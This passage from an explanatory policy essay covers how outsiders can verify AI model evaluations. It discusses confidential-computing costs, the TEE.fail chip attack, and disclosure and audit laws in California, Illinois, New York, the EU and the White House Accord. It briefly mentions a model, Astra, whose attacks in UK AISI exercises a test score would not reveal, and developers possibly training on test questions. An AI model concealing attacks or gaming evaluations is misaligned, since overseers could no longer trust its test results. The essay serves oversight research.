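Schnabl and colleagues tried this on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their sealed environment had no GPU, so it produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. They report a cost overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure matches their data for an ordinary processor without the sealed environment. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9%.

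Newer GPUs have their own sealed environments, which removes most of this slowdown. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of only 1–3% on the newer B200 when they set it up well, and 30–40% with standard software. They work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from a low figure, but the H100 measurement makes their result plausible. Testing a large model on trusted hardware can therefore cost little more than usual, while a proof makes it many times more expensive.

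In return, everyone has to trust that nobody has broken into the chip. In October 2025, Daniel Genkin and colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the machine. An AI developer that tests its model in its own data center has physical access, so a third party should run the computers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several manufacturers. This would make a false score harder to produce, but the weights could leak from each extra machine.

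Either method shows outsiders at most that a committed model got a certain score on a certain test. Even a flawless proof that Astra scored zero on the planted-flag test would not have revealed its attacks in UK AISI's exercises, or whether OpenAI had trained on the test questions.

Ticong points out that customers have to get a model's commitment from someone they trust, since a provider could publish a genuine commitment to the wrong model. If an auditor examined the model, judged whether the tests supported the safety claims and published the commitment in her report, customers could check that they were using the model she had examined.

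### Disclosure laws and audit laws

Using the technical tools is voluntary, and companies might use them only for tests they expect to pass. Legislators have started to decide what developers must publish and what someone else must check.

| Rule | What it relies on | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | State-designated auditors, whom companies may choose to hire | In force from January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 |
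| California AB 1405 | Registration of auditors | From January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits | From 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | In force from January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Reports to a regulator and outside evaluation | Published July 2025 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary controls and outside auditors | Signed September 2026 |

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report that states how far outside evaluators were involved. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that lies in its report can face a penalty. But someone has to discover the lie first, most likely an employee. The law also protects whistleblowers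 (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*).

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on September 9, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire one. To be designated, an organization must be free of the assessed company's control, and its fee can't depend on the result. But the company can choose and pay its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system.

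SB 813 also does little to promote release. Designated auditors must send the state an annual report on their methods and changes in their funding, but they don't have to report what they found at any company. If they redact a document, they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They don't have to say whether the removals affect a conclusion, which is what a reader most needs to know.

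From 2029, AB 1405 will allow only people on a state registry to carry out the audits it covers, and the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The audit report goes to the company, and the law's official summary mentions no duty to publish it.

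If AB 1405 defines an audit the same way as SB 813, it covers examinations of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A graduate student who downloads and tests an open model would then not have to register. That would be the right result, because requiring a license to examine public files would remove the main advantage of release.

California's audits are optional, so demand for them has to come from something other than a legal requirement. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss pressure from insurers, large customers and investors. SB 813 adds a small incentive by letting courts consider an audit in cases about harm from an AI system, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

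Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. California has until that same year to publish its criteria for designating auditors, so companies in Illinois may need audits before there is a widely accepted way to judge auditors. New York's RAISE Act is closer to SB 53. It requires developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

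The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines disclosure with outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models and publish a summary if the public needs one to understand the risks. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and its chains of thought.

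The White House Accord has the least force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on September 29 to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can leave the accord without breaking any law.

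### What the Digital Services Act shows

The EU has combined compulsory audits with compulsory access for researchers, though for online platforms rather than AI models. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report, but may remove confidential material.

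Researchers can also apply for a platform's internal data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. A national regulator, rather than the platform, approves the researchers. It checks that they belong to a research organization, have no commercial interest in the outcome, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and promise to publish their results free of charge. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would expose trade secrets or weaken security. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

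The two duties support each other. The annual audit covers the platform's other obligations under the Act, including researcher access, so an auditor can check inside the company whether it rejected valid requests or supplied incomplete data. Researchers can spend years on a question that an auditor would cover in a few pages, and they don't depend on the platform for future contracts.

So far, platforms have often resisted giving access. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it so burdensome for researchers to get public data that they often ended up with partial or unreliable data. In December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. That investigation took two years, during which X also published its first annual audit. The procedure for giving researchers access to internal data has operated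 only since October 29, 2025, so it is too early to judge how often they will find something auditors missed.

AI developers would have similar reasons to resist. An auditor can report that researchers aren't getting the data they were promised, but X's case suggests that a company may not hand over the data until a regulator can fine it.
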